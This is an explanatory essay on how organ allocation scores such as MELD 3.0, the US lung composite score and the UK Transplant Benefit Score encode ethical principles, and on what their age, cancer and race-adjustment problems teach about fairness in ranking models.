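The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, turns sickest first into arithmetic. It estimates how likely a patient is to die within about three months without a transplant. OPTN began using version 3.0 in 2023. For an adult it is:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

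Every term except the first and the last comes from a blood test. Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver cannot clear. INR measures how slowly the blood clots, which depends on the liver because it makes most clotting proteins. The liver also makes albumin, so a low level can indicate that the liver is working poorly. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, as they often do in advanced liver disease, and sodium falls as the body retains water.

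"ln" is the natural logarithm, so doubling a value always adds the same number of points. If albumin is normal, a rise in creatinine from 1 to 2 adds 7.7 points, and so does a rise from 1.5 to 3. The two subtracted terms keep the formula from counting overlapping signs of illness twice. Women receive an extra 1.33 points because they tend to have less muscle and therefore less creatinine, so the older formula made them look healthier than they were. Limits on each blood value keep extreme results from dominating, and the software rounds the total to a whole number between 6 and 40.

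A woman with bilirubin of 4, INR of 1.8, creatinine of 1.5, sodium of 132 and albumin of 2.8 scores 26.7, which rounds to 27. A man with identical results scores 25.

The MELD formula has no term for what happens after the transplant. Two patients with a score of 27 have the same priority even if one would live for twenty years with a new liver and the other for one year.

### The lung composite score

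American lung allocation combines several principles in one number. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* lists eight criteria. Each patient gets a rating between 0 and 100% on every criterion. The software multiplies each rating by a published weight and adds the results. The patient with the highest total receives the first offer.

The guide works through the case of a 69-year-old who once donated an organ and whose hospital is 260 nautical miles from the donor's.

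| Criterion | Weight (maximum points) | This patient | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 23.6111 | 200 days expected within one year without a transplant | 13.69% | 3.2324 |
| Expected outcome | 23.6111 | 1,270 days expected within five years after a transplant | 69.55% | 16.4215 |
| Blood type | 4.7222 | B | 44.76% | 2.1138 |
| Antibodies against donor tissue | 4.7222 | Incompatible with 51% of donors | 9.51% | 0.4491 |
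| Height | 4.7222 | 195 cm | 18.23% | 0.8609 |
| Under 18 when listed | 18.8889 | No | 0% | 0 |
| Past living donor | 4.7222 | Yes | 100% | 4.7222 |
| Distance | 15.0000 | 260 nautical miles | 85.93% | 12.8895 |
| **Total** | **99.9999** | | | **40.6894** |

The rating for expected outcome is simply the number of days divided by 1,826, the number of days in five years. Urgency follows a curve:

Urgency rating = (25^(1 − days/365) − 1) / 24

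For this patient, 1 − 200/365 is 0.452, and 25 to that power is about 4.29. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 24 gives 13.69%. The curve is steep for people close to death and nearly flat for those who will probably survive the year. If this patient's expected survival fell from 200 days to 20, the urgency points would rise from 3.2 to 19.6.

The score includes blood type, antibodies and height for the sake of equality. They make some patients incompatible with most donors, and those patients would otherwise wait longer through no fault of their own. The curve for antibodies and height is also steep. A patient incompatible with half of all donors gets about 9% of the available points, and one incompatible with 99% gets about 95%.

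Most of the principles discussed above appear in the score. Children's priority is a version of youngest first, and the points for past donors reflect reciprocity. Distance counts for reasons of utility, since long journeys cost money and can damage the lungs. Persad and colleagues recommended excluding both waiting time and urgency. The score leaves out waiting time but gives urgency as much weight as expected outcome.

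These weights have applied since 7 May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes them as an emergency measure that raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and cut the others in proportion. The measure will expire after twelve months unless OPTN's board adopts it permanently.

### What a weighted sum permits

Before 2023, OPTN allocated lungs in tiers. The software first sorted patients into groups, for example those with the donor's exact blood type at hospitals within 250 nautical miles, and compared medical scores only within each group. A patient at a hospital 251 nautical miles away came after everyone in that group, however ill he was. This kind of strict priority is also called lexical priority, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

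A weighted sum lets a strong claim on one criterion make up for a weak claim on another, so every pair of criteria has an exchange rate that anyone can calculate from the weights. Having donated an organ is worth 4.7222 points, the same as 365 days of expected survival after the transplant. Losing one expected day of life on the waiting list adds as much to the score as two-thirds of a day of survival after the transplant if the patient is almost certain to live out the year, and as much as 17 days if the patient is about to die.

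A simplified score for patients A to D shows how much the result depends on the weights. The urgency score falls from 100 to 0 as expected survival without a transplant rises from zero to five years. The expected-outcome score rises from 0 to 100 over the same range, and the waiting-time score reaches 100 at 36 months.

| Weights in % (urgency / expected outcome / waiting time) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
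| 80 / 20 / 0 | **86.8** | 74.4 | 43.6 | 50.0 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 73.0 | **81.0** | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| 10 / 90 / 0 | 54.6 | 89.8 | **91.2** | 85.0 |
| 33⅓ / 33⅓ / 33⅓ | 49.6 | 59.6 | 70.4 | **76.7** |

Any of the four can rank first on the same data. The second row also ranks them exactly by transplant benefit, because with equal weights the score amounts to years lived with a transplant minus years lived without one. The real lung score does not reduce to benefit this way, because it measures urgency over one year and on a curve.

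Critics of weighted sums argue that some claims should not be traded off against others. The 80 people who gain a week each take priority over the two who gain 30 years because the algorithm lets a large number of small benefits add up. Distance raises a similar worry. Between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, every additional 100 miles lowers a lung patient's score by 1.5 points, the same number of points as 116 days of expected survival. Part of that penalty reflects the risk to the lungs, but part reflects the cost and difficulty of transport, and it is not obvious that these should be weighed against a patient's life at all.

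The recent change gave distance more weight. The gap between the nearest and the farthest hospital used to be worth two years of expected survival and is now worth more than three. Neeraj Sinha, in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, accepts that inefficiency is a problem but objects to solving it with points taken from children and from patients who are hard to match. According to RT Magazine, researchers at the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modelled the change and found that policies emphasising distance push hard-to-match patients, such as those with blood type O, further down the list.

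Strict priority would protect such claims, but if urgency always came first and expected outcome only broke ties, A would get the liver even if it gave him only one extra day. Persad and colleagues reject strict ordering for scarce treatments. They point out that John Rawls, the philosopher best known for it, thought it suited basic rights and liberties but not the distribution of particular goods. They also warn against very unequal weights, because they consider a system that gives one principle five or ten times the weight of another to be, in effect, a single-principle system.

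Designers can combine the two approaches by leaving factors that should never count, such as wealth or race, out of the weighted sum and scoring only patients who meet a minimum expected benefit. OPTN's ethics committee discusses such thresholds as "guardrails" for disadvantaged groups, but warns that using many would make the system less efficient and harder for patients to understand. A weighted sum with a few fixed limits seems better than either method alone. Even then, the score itself can contain hard boundaries. For example, a lung patient listed the day before her eighteenth birthday gets 18.9 points that she would not get if listed two days later.

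### The principle inside a ranking model

When OPTN prepared to replace the old lung tiers, analysts calculated the weights that the existing rules implied. Distance accounted for 81% of the ranking, urgency for 7% and survival after the transplant for 3%. A committee would probably struggle to defend those figures in public. They resulted from the order in which the software sorted patients, but they still amounted to an allocation principle.

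A rule can also have unintended effects. In 1989 the United States gave more weight to immune-system compatibility when allocating kidneys. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the proportion of African Americans among recipients fell, and that many people thought the result unjust although nobody had overtly discriminated.

Developers of ranking software make the same kind of choice when they decide what a model should predict. They adopt sickest first if they train it to predict death without treatment and sort patients by the result, and best expected outcome if they train it to predict survival after treatment. A model trained to imitate past decisions will tend to reproduce the principle behind them, which for lungs would have been mostly distance. OPTN's ethics committee asks that agreed goals determine what a model measures and how much each measurement counts, so that an allocation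 system does not become a "super calculator" driven by its own computations rather than by those goals.

The same is true outside medicine. Suppose a city has fewer subsidised flats than applicants and uses software to rank the applicants by how likely they are to keep up a tenancy. This is the rule that favours patient C, though the developers may think of it as a neutral forecast. An applicant who will be sleeping in a car next week is in patient A's position, and the software may well rank her last.

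## Defining benefit: the UK liver allocation score

British liver allocation shows how much can depend on what a ranking model predicts. Until 2018, a liver from a donor who had died of a brain injury went to a transplant centre in the donor's part of the country. The centre then chose the recipient, mainly by urgency. On 20 March 2018, NHSBT introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme, which offers most of these livers to named patients on a single national list, in order of their Transplant Benefit Scores.

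According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the scheme's ethical aim is to give each liver to the patient most likely to benefit from it, so that the available livers add more years of life and fewer people die waiting. In practice, the score tends to favour people over 60, even though young adults have the most years to gain. Nobody seems to have intended this.

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that most countries, including Australia, have instead relied on MELD or a variant of it, partly because survival after a transplant is so hard to predict.

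### How the score works

The score ranks only some of the people waiting. According to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, super-urgent patients, who will not live long without a transplant, come first, in order of waiting time, followed by a few small groups. A random draw then reserves about one liver in ten for people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whose burden the usual blood tests do not measure. The remaining livers go to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, in order of score.

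The UK liver allocation score uses 21 characteristics of the patient, including age, blood results and whether they have cancer, and seven of the donor (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*). One statistical model uses this information to estimate how long the patient would live if they stayed on the waiting list, and another estimates how long they would live with this particular liver. Both estimates are capped at five years.

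Neither model predicts a date of death. Each gives the chance that the patient will still be alive at every point in the five years, and adding up those chances gives the number of days he can expect to live within that period. Someone with an 80% chance of being alive on each of the 1,826 days would have an expected survival of 1,461 days. Statisticians call this figure the restricted mean survival time. The score is a subtraction:

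Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant, both within five years

The developers fitted a waiting-list model and a post-transplant model to records in the UK Transplant Registry, then simulated who would have received each liver in a separate set of records. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) reports that they compared ranking patients by the waiting-list model alone, by the post-transplant model alone and by the difference between their predictions. They chose the difference, based on deaths on the list and years of life. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* adds that Britain judges such a scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the list. This is a sensible safeguard, because a scheme judged only from the day of surgery could look successful by giving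 livers to the healthiest patients and letting the others die.

### The five-year limit

Suppose a younger patient would live 2 years without a transplant and 25 with one, while an older patient would live 0.7 years without one and 10 with one. The calculated benefit to each depends on how many years ahead we count.

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Benefit within 5 years | Benefit within 10 years | Lifetime benefit |
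|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 2 | 25 | 3 | 8 | **23** |
| Older | 0.7 | 10 | **4.3** | **9.3** | 9.3 |

Over a lifetime, the younger patient would gain more than twice as many years from a transplant as the older patient, but a score that counts only the first five years ranks the older patient first. Both would survive all five years with a new liver, so their ranking depends only on how long each would live without one. Extending the limit to ten years does not change the order in this example, and the younger patient ranks first only when the limit exceeds 11.3 years. Real forecasts are probabilities, so this threshold would vary between patients, but a modest extension may help less than its supporters hope.

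The developers chose a five-year limit because they had no data for a longer period. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group objected in 2015, three years before the launch, warning that the limit would understate how much younger people would gain. The group also pointed out that children and small adults had priority for small livers, while other young adults would have to compete with everyone.

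In 2024 Attia and several of the same colleagues measured how much age affects the score. They used records of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and disease severe enough for the UK waiting list. They combined the records with synthetic data, calculated the scores and compared two age groups.

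| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease severity, UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Disease severity, MELD 3.0 | 18 | 18 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

UKELD is a British severity score that, like MELD, relies on blood tests. The two groups were equally ill by either measure, but the older group's median Transplant Benefit Score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of that gap comes from the waiting-list model, whose predictions for the two groups differ by 598 days, while the post-transplant predictions differ by only 26 days.

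Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even when their disease was too mild for the waiting list (a UKELD below 49). Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to expect one. The researchers compared the UK score with the American and Eurotransplant systems, which gave no priority by age.

Attia and colleagues caution that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the benefit predictions inaccurate. Their own results come from one unit's patients and describe calculated scores, so they cannot show how many younger people missed a transplant because of the formula.

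Evidence from actual patients supports the same conclusion but is less precise. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. In November 2023 the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that the score would decide her place. She learned that doctors could not override it and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and used it to see how age changed the result.

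A Birmingham liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHSBT replied that over three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 through other routes. The specialist's claim was therefore too strong, but judging whether younger patients had a fair chance also requires knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were.

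### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Patients also lived longer after joining the list, and survival after surgery did not worsen. Death rates on the list had differed by age but became roughly equal.

These results complicate the charge of unfairness. If two patients have the same blood results but the older one is more likely to die this year, a sickest-first rule would give the older patient the liver. Counting benefit over a longer period would move some livers back to younger people, but some older patients who now survive would die waiting.

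This is a good defence of sickest first, but NHSBT had announced a scheme based on benefit. Narayanan and colleagues point out that about 85% of recipients survive five years, so expected survival with a transplant over that period is about four and a half years for most groups of patients. The score subtracts expected survival without a transplant from this nearly constant number, so it ranks patients by urgency. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the scheme saved lives because it measured urgency better than the old formula did, or because a national list let livers reach very ill patients in regions that had been short of them. Both explanations are plausible, but NHSBT changed the formula and introduced the national list on the same day, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate their effects.

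Later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports the proportion of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, so at least one year was slightly worse than under the old system. Covid-19 and changes in the supply of livers also affect these figures, so the score may still be helping, but the figures make it hard to credit the score with a lasting reduction in deaths.

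### Why cancer seemed to prolong life

For most of the score's first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received a liver through it. They were 58% more likely than other patients with chronic liver disease to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

Giving cancer patients low priority may be justified. Using American data, *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* found that patients without cancer were likely to gain more from a transplant, because their livers worked less well. But this doesn't explain a flaw in the British score. When Attia and colleagues added a cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and changed nothing else, the model predicted longer survival without a transplant, roughly twice as long if the tumour was small. This reduced the patients' chance of being offered a liver.

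The developers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the people in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and the absurdity appeared only when someone put the same imaginary patient through both. They compare the case to an older model which predicted that asthma lowered the risk of complications from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients in the data did have fewer complications, because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping those patients safe.

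Waiting-list records pose a similar problem. Doctors tend to transplant patients as they become sicker, so a very ill patient's waiting-list record often stops shortly before she would have died without a transplant. A model that ignores this can overestimate how long such patients survive without one. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (Prosepe, van Geloven and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving extra weight to similarly ill patients who stayed on the list, so that they stand in for those who left it. In simulations, this improved the estimates of benefit. The method works only if the records contain everything that influenced both survival and the choice of who received an organ, which is a demanding requirement for hospital data.

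NHSBT found the cancer problem through its monitoring, and its statisticians updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023, after a discussion in the monitoring committee, NHSBT made another correction by hand. It set the effect of being in hospital to zero for people without cancer, even though this had been a statistically significant predictor for them. Neither change altered the five-year limit.

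### The review of the scheme

NHSBT then began a formal review of the whole scheme. In April 2025 seven patient organisations sent a joint response, which PSC Support published as *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. The organisations accepted that fewer people had died waiting. They asked NHSBT to have the formula independently checked, to explain publicly how much each factor counts, and to reconsider the weight on age and the five-year limit, since longer records now existed. They also asked whether the cancer correction had worked.

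The groups also wanted quality of life to count. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, wrote of being able to do nothing but nap on the sofa by the second year. Someone in that condition may face little risk of dying soon and so get a low score.

The committee's draft recommendations followed in September and accepted much of this, according to *NLOS*, a reply to the draft from the charity PSC Support. The committee proposed a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors that UKELD leaves out. Age would no longer enter the calculation as an "unadjusted variable". The committee also proposed an appeals process for patients and a tool for calculating scores. It wanted to bring cancer and variant syndromes into the main system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

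A score based on need would return to ranking patients by urgency. If Narayanan and colleagues are right about how the present score behaves, this may change the ranking less than the new name suggests. Age is difficult to handle because older patients do seem to die sooner on the waiting list than younger patients with the same blood results, so ignoring age altogether would hide a real danger to them. The word "unadjusted" leaves room to count age with a correction, but someone will have to decide how large the correction should be, which cannot be determined from survival data.

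Quality of life could also affect the score in two opposite ways. The patient groups want a poor quality of life on the waiting list to raise a person's priority. Other schemes weight the years of life gained by their quality, which, as Narayanan and colleagues note, can lower the priority of disabled people. The review committee admitted that nobody yet has a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

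By November 2025 NHSBT's statisticians were examining the recommendations' likely effects, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). A month later Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete. The next phase would be led by Ian Rowe, one of the researchers who exposed the cancer anomaly, and Lisa Mumford, who heads NHSBT's transplant statistics. In July 2026 *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the current method, and NHSBT does not appear to have launched a replacement by early December.

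The rules for allocating hearts have changed faster, at least at the last stage. On 2 December 2026, NHSBT announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week, after doctors and families protested that children waited five times as long as adults. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the old rules placed children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older.

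### Choosing and checking a prediction target

AI developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they train a model to predict something close to it. Narayanan and colleagues call the gap between the two a "target-construct mismatch". The liver scheme was meant to maximise years of life gained, but its models predicted only the gain within five years.

Inspecting the inputs would not have revealed this, because the effect of age depends on what the model predicts. A model of lifetime benefit would usually favour the young, while the five-year model favours the old. NHSBT's public explanations emphasised the list of patient and donor characteristics, which is often where people start looking for bias. Developers who want outsiders to judge a system therefore need to publish exactly what it predicts and over what period.

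The same problem can arise outside medicine. Suppose an employment office has one place left on a training course and ranks applicants by how much the course would raise their income in the first year. A 60-year-old who would gain £3,000 ranks above a 25-year-old who would gain £2,500, even if the younger applicant would keep earning the extra money for forty years. The office may have good reasons to help the older applicant, but it should not choose her merely because its records cover only the first year.

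Developers could test for this before launch by running the ranking with several time limits and seeing whose position changes. They could also check whether each part of a score changes the order, which in the liver scheme would have shown how little the post-transplant model contributed. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the simulations before launch already contained clear signs of trouble, but researchers reported the weakness only about a decade after the score was developed.

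They suggest three ways to reduce the age bias: collect better data, remove age from the formula, or require the software to keep recipients' ages close to a distribution that society considers fair. They dislike removing age, though they admit it would be easier to defend to the public. The third option has the advantage of making the value judgement explicit, but someone must first define a fair distribution.

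Monitoring after launch depends on what people choose to count. Total deaths could fall while younger patients waited longer, so Attia and colleagues called in 2024 for measures beyond overall waiting-list mortality. How to compare groups is a separate mathematical question. Patients can also help with monitoring if they can calculate their own scores, as Meredith did.

The data and software need checking as well as the formula. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) requires centres to keep sending updated patient information, because an old blood test can put someone in the wrong place on the list. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver software that altered how many patients appeared on its ranked lists. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change after eight days.

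Correcting the rules took much longer. In September 2025, PSC Support complained that changes to the liver scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years after NHSBT's advisers agreed them, and asked for computer systems that could keep up with agreed changes.

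## Fair claims and statistical fairness

The word "fair" has two senses in debates about ranking systems. In machine learning, it usually refers to a mathematical condition that compares a model's outputs or errors across groups, such as men and women. In organ allocation, a fair ranking gives patients with equal claims equal priority and puts those with stronger claims first. A ranking can meet the mathematical condition and still place people with weaker claims ahead of people with stronger ones.

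### Three statistical criteria

Suppose a model estimates each patient's chance of dying within a year without a transplant, and everyone whose estimate is above a cut-off gets priority. Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, would mean that the same proportion of each group gets priority, regardless of how ill the people in each group are.

A model has equal error rates when it makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. One kind is passing over a patient who would die without a transplant, and the other is giving priority to a patient who would have survived the year without one.

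Calibration means that a score has the same meaning for every group. If a calibrated model gives some patients a 20% risk of death, about 20% of those patients in each group will die.

The criteria can conflict. Imagine two groups of 100 patients. The model gives every patient a risk of either 80% or 20%, and those with 80% get priority. The table shows what would happen if nobody received a transplant.

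| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a predicted risk of 80% | 50 | 20 |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 20% | 50 | 80 |
| Patients who would die | 50 | 32 |
| Would die but do not get priority | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Would survive but get priority | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, so in both groups 80% of the patients with a predicted risk of 80% would die. Yet the model misses half of the patients in group Y who would die, but only a fifth of those in group X. A lower cut-off for group Y would catch more of them, but some patients with the same risk would then be treated differently because of their group. With a single cut-off, a calibrated score will generally produce unequal error rates when death rates differ between groups and the predictions are imperfect, so somebody has to decide whether calibration or equal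 error rates matter more.

### What the criteria leave out

A model can satisfy all three criteria and still rank patients by the wrong claim. Suppose 20 livers are available for two groups of 20 patients, and each group has the same mix of people.

| Patients in each group | Chance of being alive in five years without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 stable patients | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
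| 10 urgent patients | 10% | 70% | 60 points |

A model ranks 40 patients by their chance of being alive five years after a transplant, and its estimates are correct. All 20 livers go to stable patients, ten in each group. The score is calibrated, and the two groups have equal selection rates and error rates because they are identical. After five years, about 20 patients will be alive, 18 who received a liver and two who did not. If the livers had gone to the urgent patients, about 30 would be alive.

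Comparing the groups cannot reveal this mistake, because it occurs equally in both. It comes from the choice of what to predict. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* likewise identifies the definition of an algorithm's objective as a possible threat to equal access.

An allocation can respect every patient's claim and still select two groups at different rates. Suppose everyone agrees that livers should go to the most urgent patients, and 40 livers are available for two groups of 100 patients each. The first group has 30 urgent patients and the second has ten. Giving a liver to every urgent patient selects 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. To equalise the rates, the allocation body would have to give 20 livers to each group, so ten urgent patients in the first group would go without while ten patients in the second who could have waited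 received livers.

Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). If both groups received kidneys in proportion to their share of the population, Black patients would get far too few.

Unequal selection rates are still worth investigating, since they may result from measuring need badly. Equal error rates come closer to the idea of fair claims, because they mean that a system finds people in need equally well in each group. But this holds only if the model predicts the right claim and the records measure it correctly.

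### Different standards for different organs

American transplantation uses different standards for different organs. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale and colleagues, BMC Medical Ethics, 2024) reviews 127 articles on the scores used to allocate livers, kidneys, lungs and hearts. Liver and heart allocation put urgency first, the kidney scores aim to get more years of life from the available organs, and the lung score balances the two. Dale and colleagues describe "a marked lack of ethical uniformity", which they attribute to each score having been developed separately.

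Some of these differences are defensible. Dialysis makes urgency matter less for kidneys than for livers, and Dale and colleagues accept that organs may need different criteria. Their stronger complaint is that the scores lack explicit goals and clear reasons for including each variable, so an outsider cannot tell which differences are deliberate.

For example, they found no analysis showing that MELD had predicted death less accurately for women than for men before developers added extra points for women. They recommend separating prediction from allocation. A model would predict survival as accurately as possible, and a separate rule would set how much the prediction counts and whether anyone gets extra points for equity. A correction for a misleading blood test would then belong in the prediction, and points to make up for other obstacles would belong in the rule. This is sensible because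 people could debate each on its own terms. The lung composite score already works partly this way, with separate points for patients who are hard to match.

Dale and colleagues also want developers to check whether selection and error rates differ between groups. These checks would help with the prediction, but they cannot supply the missing goals.

The use of race in the Kidney Donor Risk Index, which estimates the quality of a donated kidney, is an easier case. The index graded kidneys from Black donors as worse. Dale and colleagues cite a study of 66,987 transplants in which removing race lowered the index's c-statistic, a measure of how well a model ranks people by risk, from 0.640 to 0.639. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so race added almost nothing to the ranking. OPTN's board approved removing race from the index in June 2024, according to the National Kidney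 Foundation's *New Policy Will Remove Race, Improve Equity in Transplantation*.

### The race adjustment in kidney tests

A different race adjustment affected patients before they were in line for a kidney. Doctors usually use a patient's creatinine level to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a low number means poor kidney function. An American adult on the kidney list starts to build up waiting time when the eGFR falls to 20 or dialysis begins, whichever happens first. Waiting time is one of the most important factors in getting a kidney.

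A widely used 1999 equation raised every Black patient's eGFR by 21%, and a later version raised it by 16%. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) trace the adjustment to a belief they consider unfounded, that Black people have more muscle on average. Under the 1999 equation, a white patient with an eGFR of 18 could start building up waiting time. A Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test would have had an eGFR of 21.8 and could not have started until the disease got worse.

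Kidney specialists argued for a long time before the adjustment was removed. Some thought removing it would be an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice, while others saw no scientific merit in treating race as a yes-or-no variable. A task force of two professional bodies unanimously recommended an equation without race, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities*. OPTN banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022.

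### Restoring lost waiting time

The ban applied only to new calculations. Black patients already on the list kept their start dates from the old equation, so they remained behind people whose kidneys had failed at the same time or later. In December 2022 OPTN's board unanimously approved a second rule, which took effect on 5 January 2023. It required every kidney programme to review its list within a year and apply for the waiting time that Black candidates had lost.

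According to *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022), a patient qualifies if the hospital finds an old test on which their eGFR was above 20 with the race adjustment and 20 or below without it. OPTN then moves the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test. A result that changes from 22 to 19 qualifies, but one that changes from 14 to 11 does not, because the patient could already have been building up time under the old equation.

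Committee members disagreed about patients whose waiting time began when they started dialysis. Some wanted to exclude them because late referrals affect patients of every race. Others replied that an inflated eGFR could cause a late referral. The committees included these patients but required a test result that crossed the threshold, which links the remedy to the harm the equation caused.

By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and 51,061 years in total, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*. The figures are from a study led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi, which compared transplant rates before and after the rule. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then levelled off. Of the candidates who regained time, 7,484 received a kidney during the study.

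The rate for other patients did not change significantly, and a commentary published with the study took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed them. Khazanchi was more cautious, pointing out that the supply of kidneys may have grown in those years (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). His caution seems right, since moving one patient up a list moves another down. But the patients who moved down had been ahead only because of a faulty measurement, so the remedy would be fair even if it had harmed them.

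Statistical criteria would not have produced this remedy. They compare a model's outputs or errors across groups, and the new equation could pass an audit while thousands of patients still had the wrong start dates. OPTN could have moved the selection rates closer together by giving every Black candidate the same credit, but it considered and rejected this option because the delay varied so much. At Northwestern University's hospital, Obayemi and colleagues found that the delay ranged from one month to 21 years. A standard credit would have given some people more time than they had lost and others far less, so restoring a claim requires working out what happened to each person.

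Regaining waiting time depends on old records. Of the 274 candidates Northwestern had to review, 109 regained time, but the hospital could find no suitable test result for 104. Nationally, fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit. Some candidates had no earlier tests because they learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed. Khazanchi worries that the policy favours people who had steady access to care and may have made some inequalities slightly worse.

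Developers of other ranking systems would face the same difficulty. If a city discovers that for two years its housing software has underestimated some applicants' need, correcting the software will not restore those applicants' places. The city can restore them only if it has kept the old data and can recalculate the rankings.

### Whether predicted behaviour should count

Few people now defend ranking a patient lower because of race, even if race helps to predict survival. The medical ethicist Robert Veatch would put equal treatment ahead of maximising benefit, according to *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*. Behaviour is harder to exclude as a reason. An American rule forbids ranking listed patients lower because drinking caused their disease, but it does not settle whether the ranking may use a prediction that a patient will drink again, since that prediction concerns how long the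 new liver will last.

In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues imagine two patients who are each twice as likely as average to reject a new liver in the first year. Patient N's higher risk comes from their immune system, while Patient B is likely to stop taking anti-rejection drugs. They argue that if the system may rank N lower, it may rank B lower too, because either transplant would waste the same amount of a scarce resource. They add that a return to drinking is the strongest available predictor of death after a liver transplant, and that transplant teams already consider such behaviour when deciding whom to list.

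The main objection is that B would suffer for something B has not done. If B dies waiting, B never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues agree that it is difficult to hold patients morally responsible for future acts, but they reply that the ranking need not blame anyone. N has done nothing wrong either, and most people accept that N's poor prospects may count against N.

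Critics also doubt that anyone can predict behaviour well enough. An early AI model for predicting harmful drinking after a liver transplant had a c-statistic of 0.692 when researchers tested it on new patients. That is close to the figure of about 0.7 that Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues give for MELD, which many countries accept. Of the patients the model flagged, 82% returned to harmful drinking. A ranking based on the model would have wrongly moved the other 18% down.

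Predictions based on behaviour could also discriminate, because poverty and addiction make some behaviours more common in disadvantaged groups. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues reply that biological risks can also vary between ethnic groups, and they suggest monitoring results and dropping predictors that are closely tied to group membership. However, monitoring will not show how many low-ranked patients the model misjudged, because nobody can observe how a patient would have behaved after a transplant that never took place.

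The argument from consistency is strong, but it assumes B's behaviour is fixed. A clinic can often help someone take medicines regularly or stay sober, and it seems unfair to rank B lower before anyone has offered that help. After B has had proper support, the case for treating B like N is much stronger.

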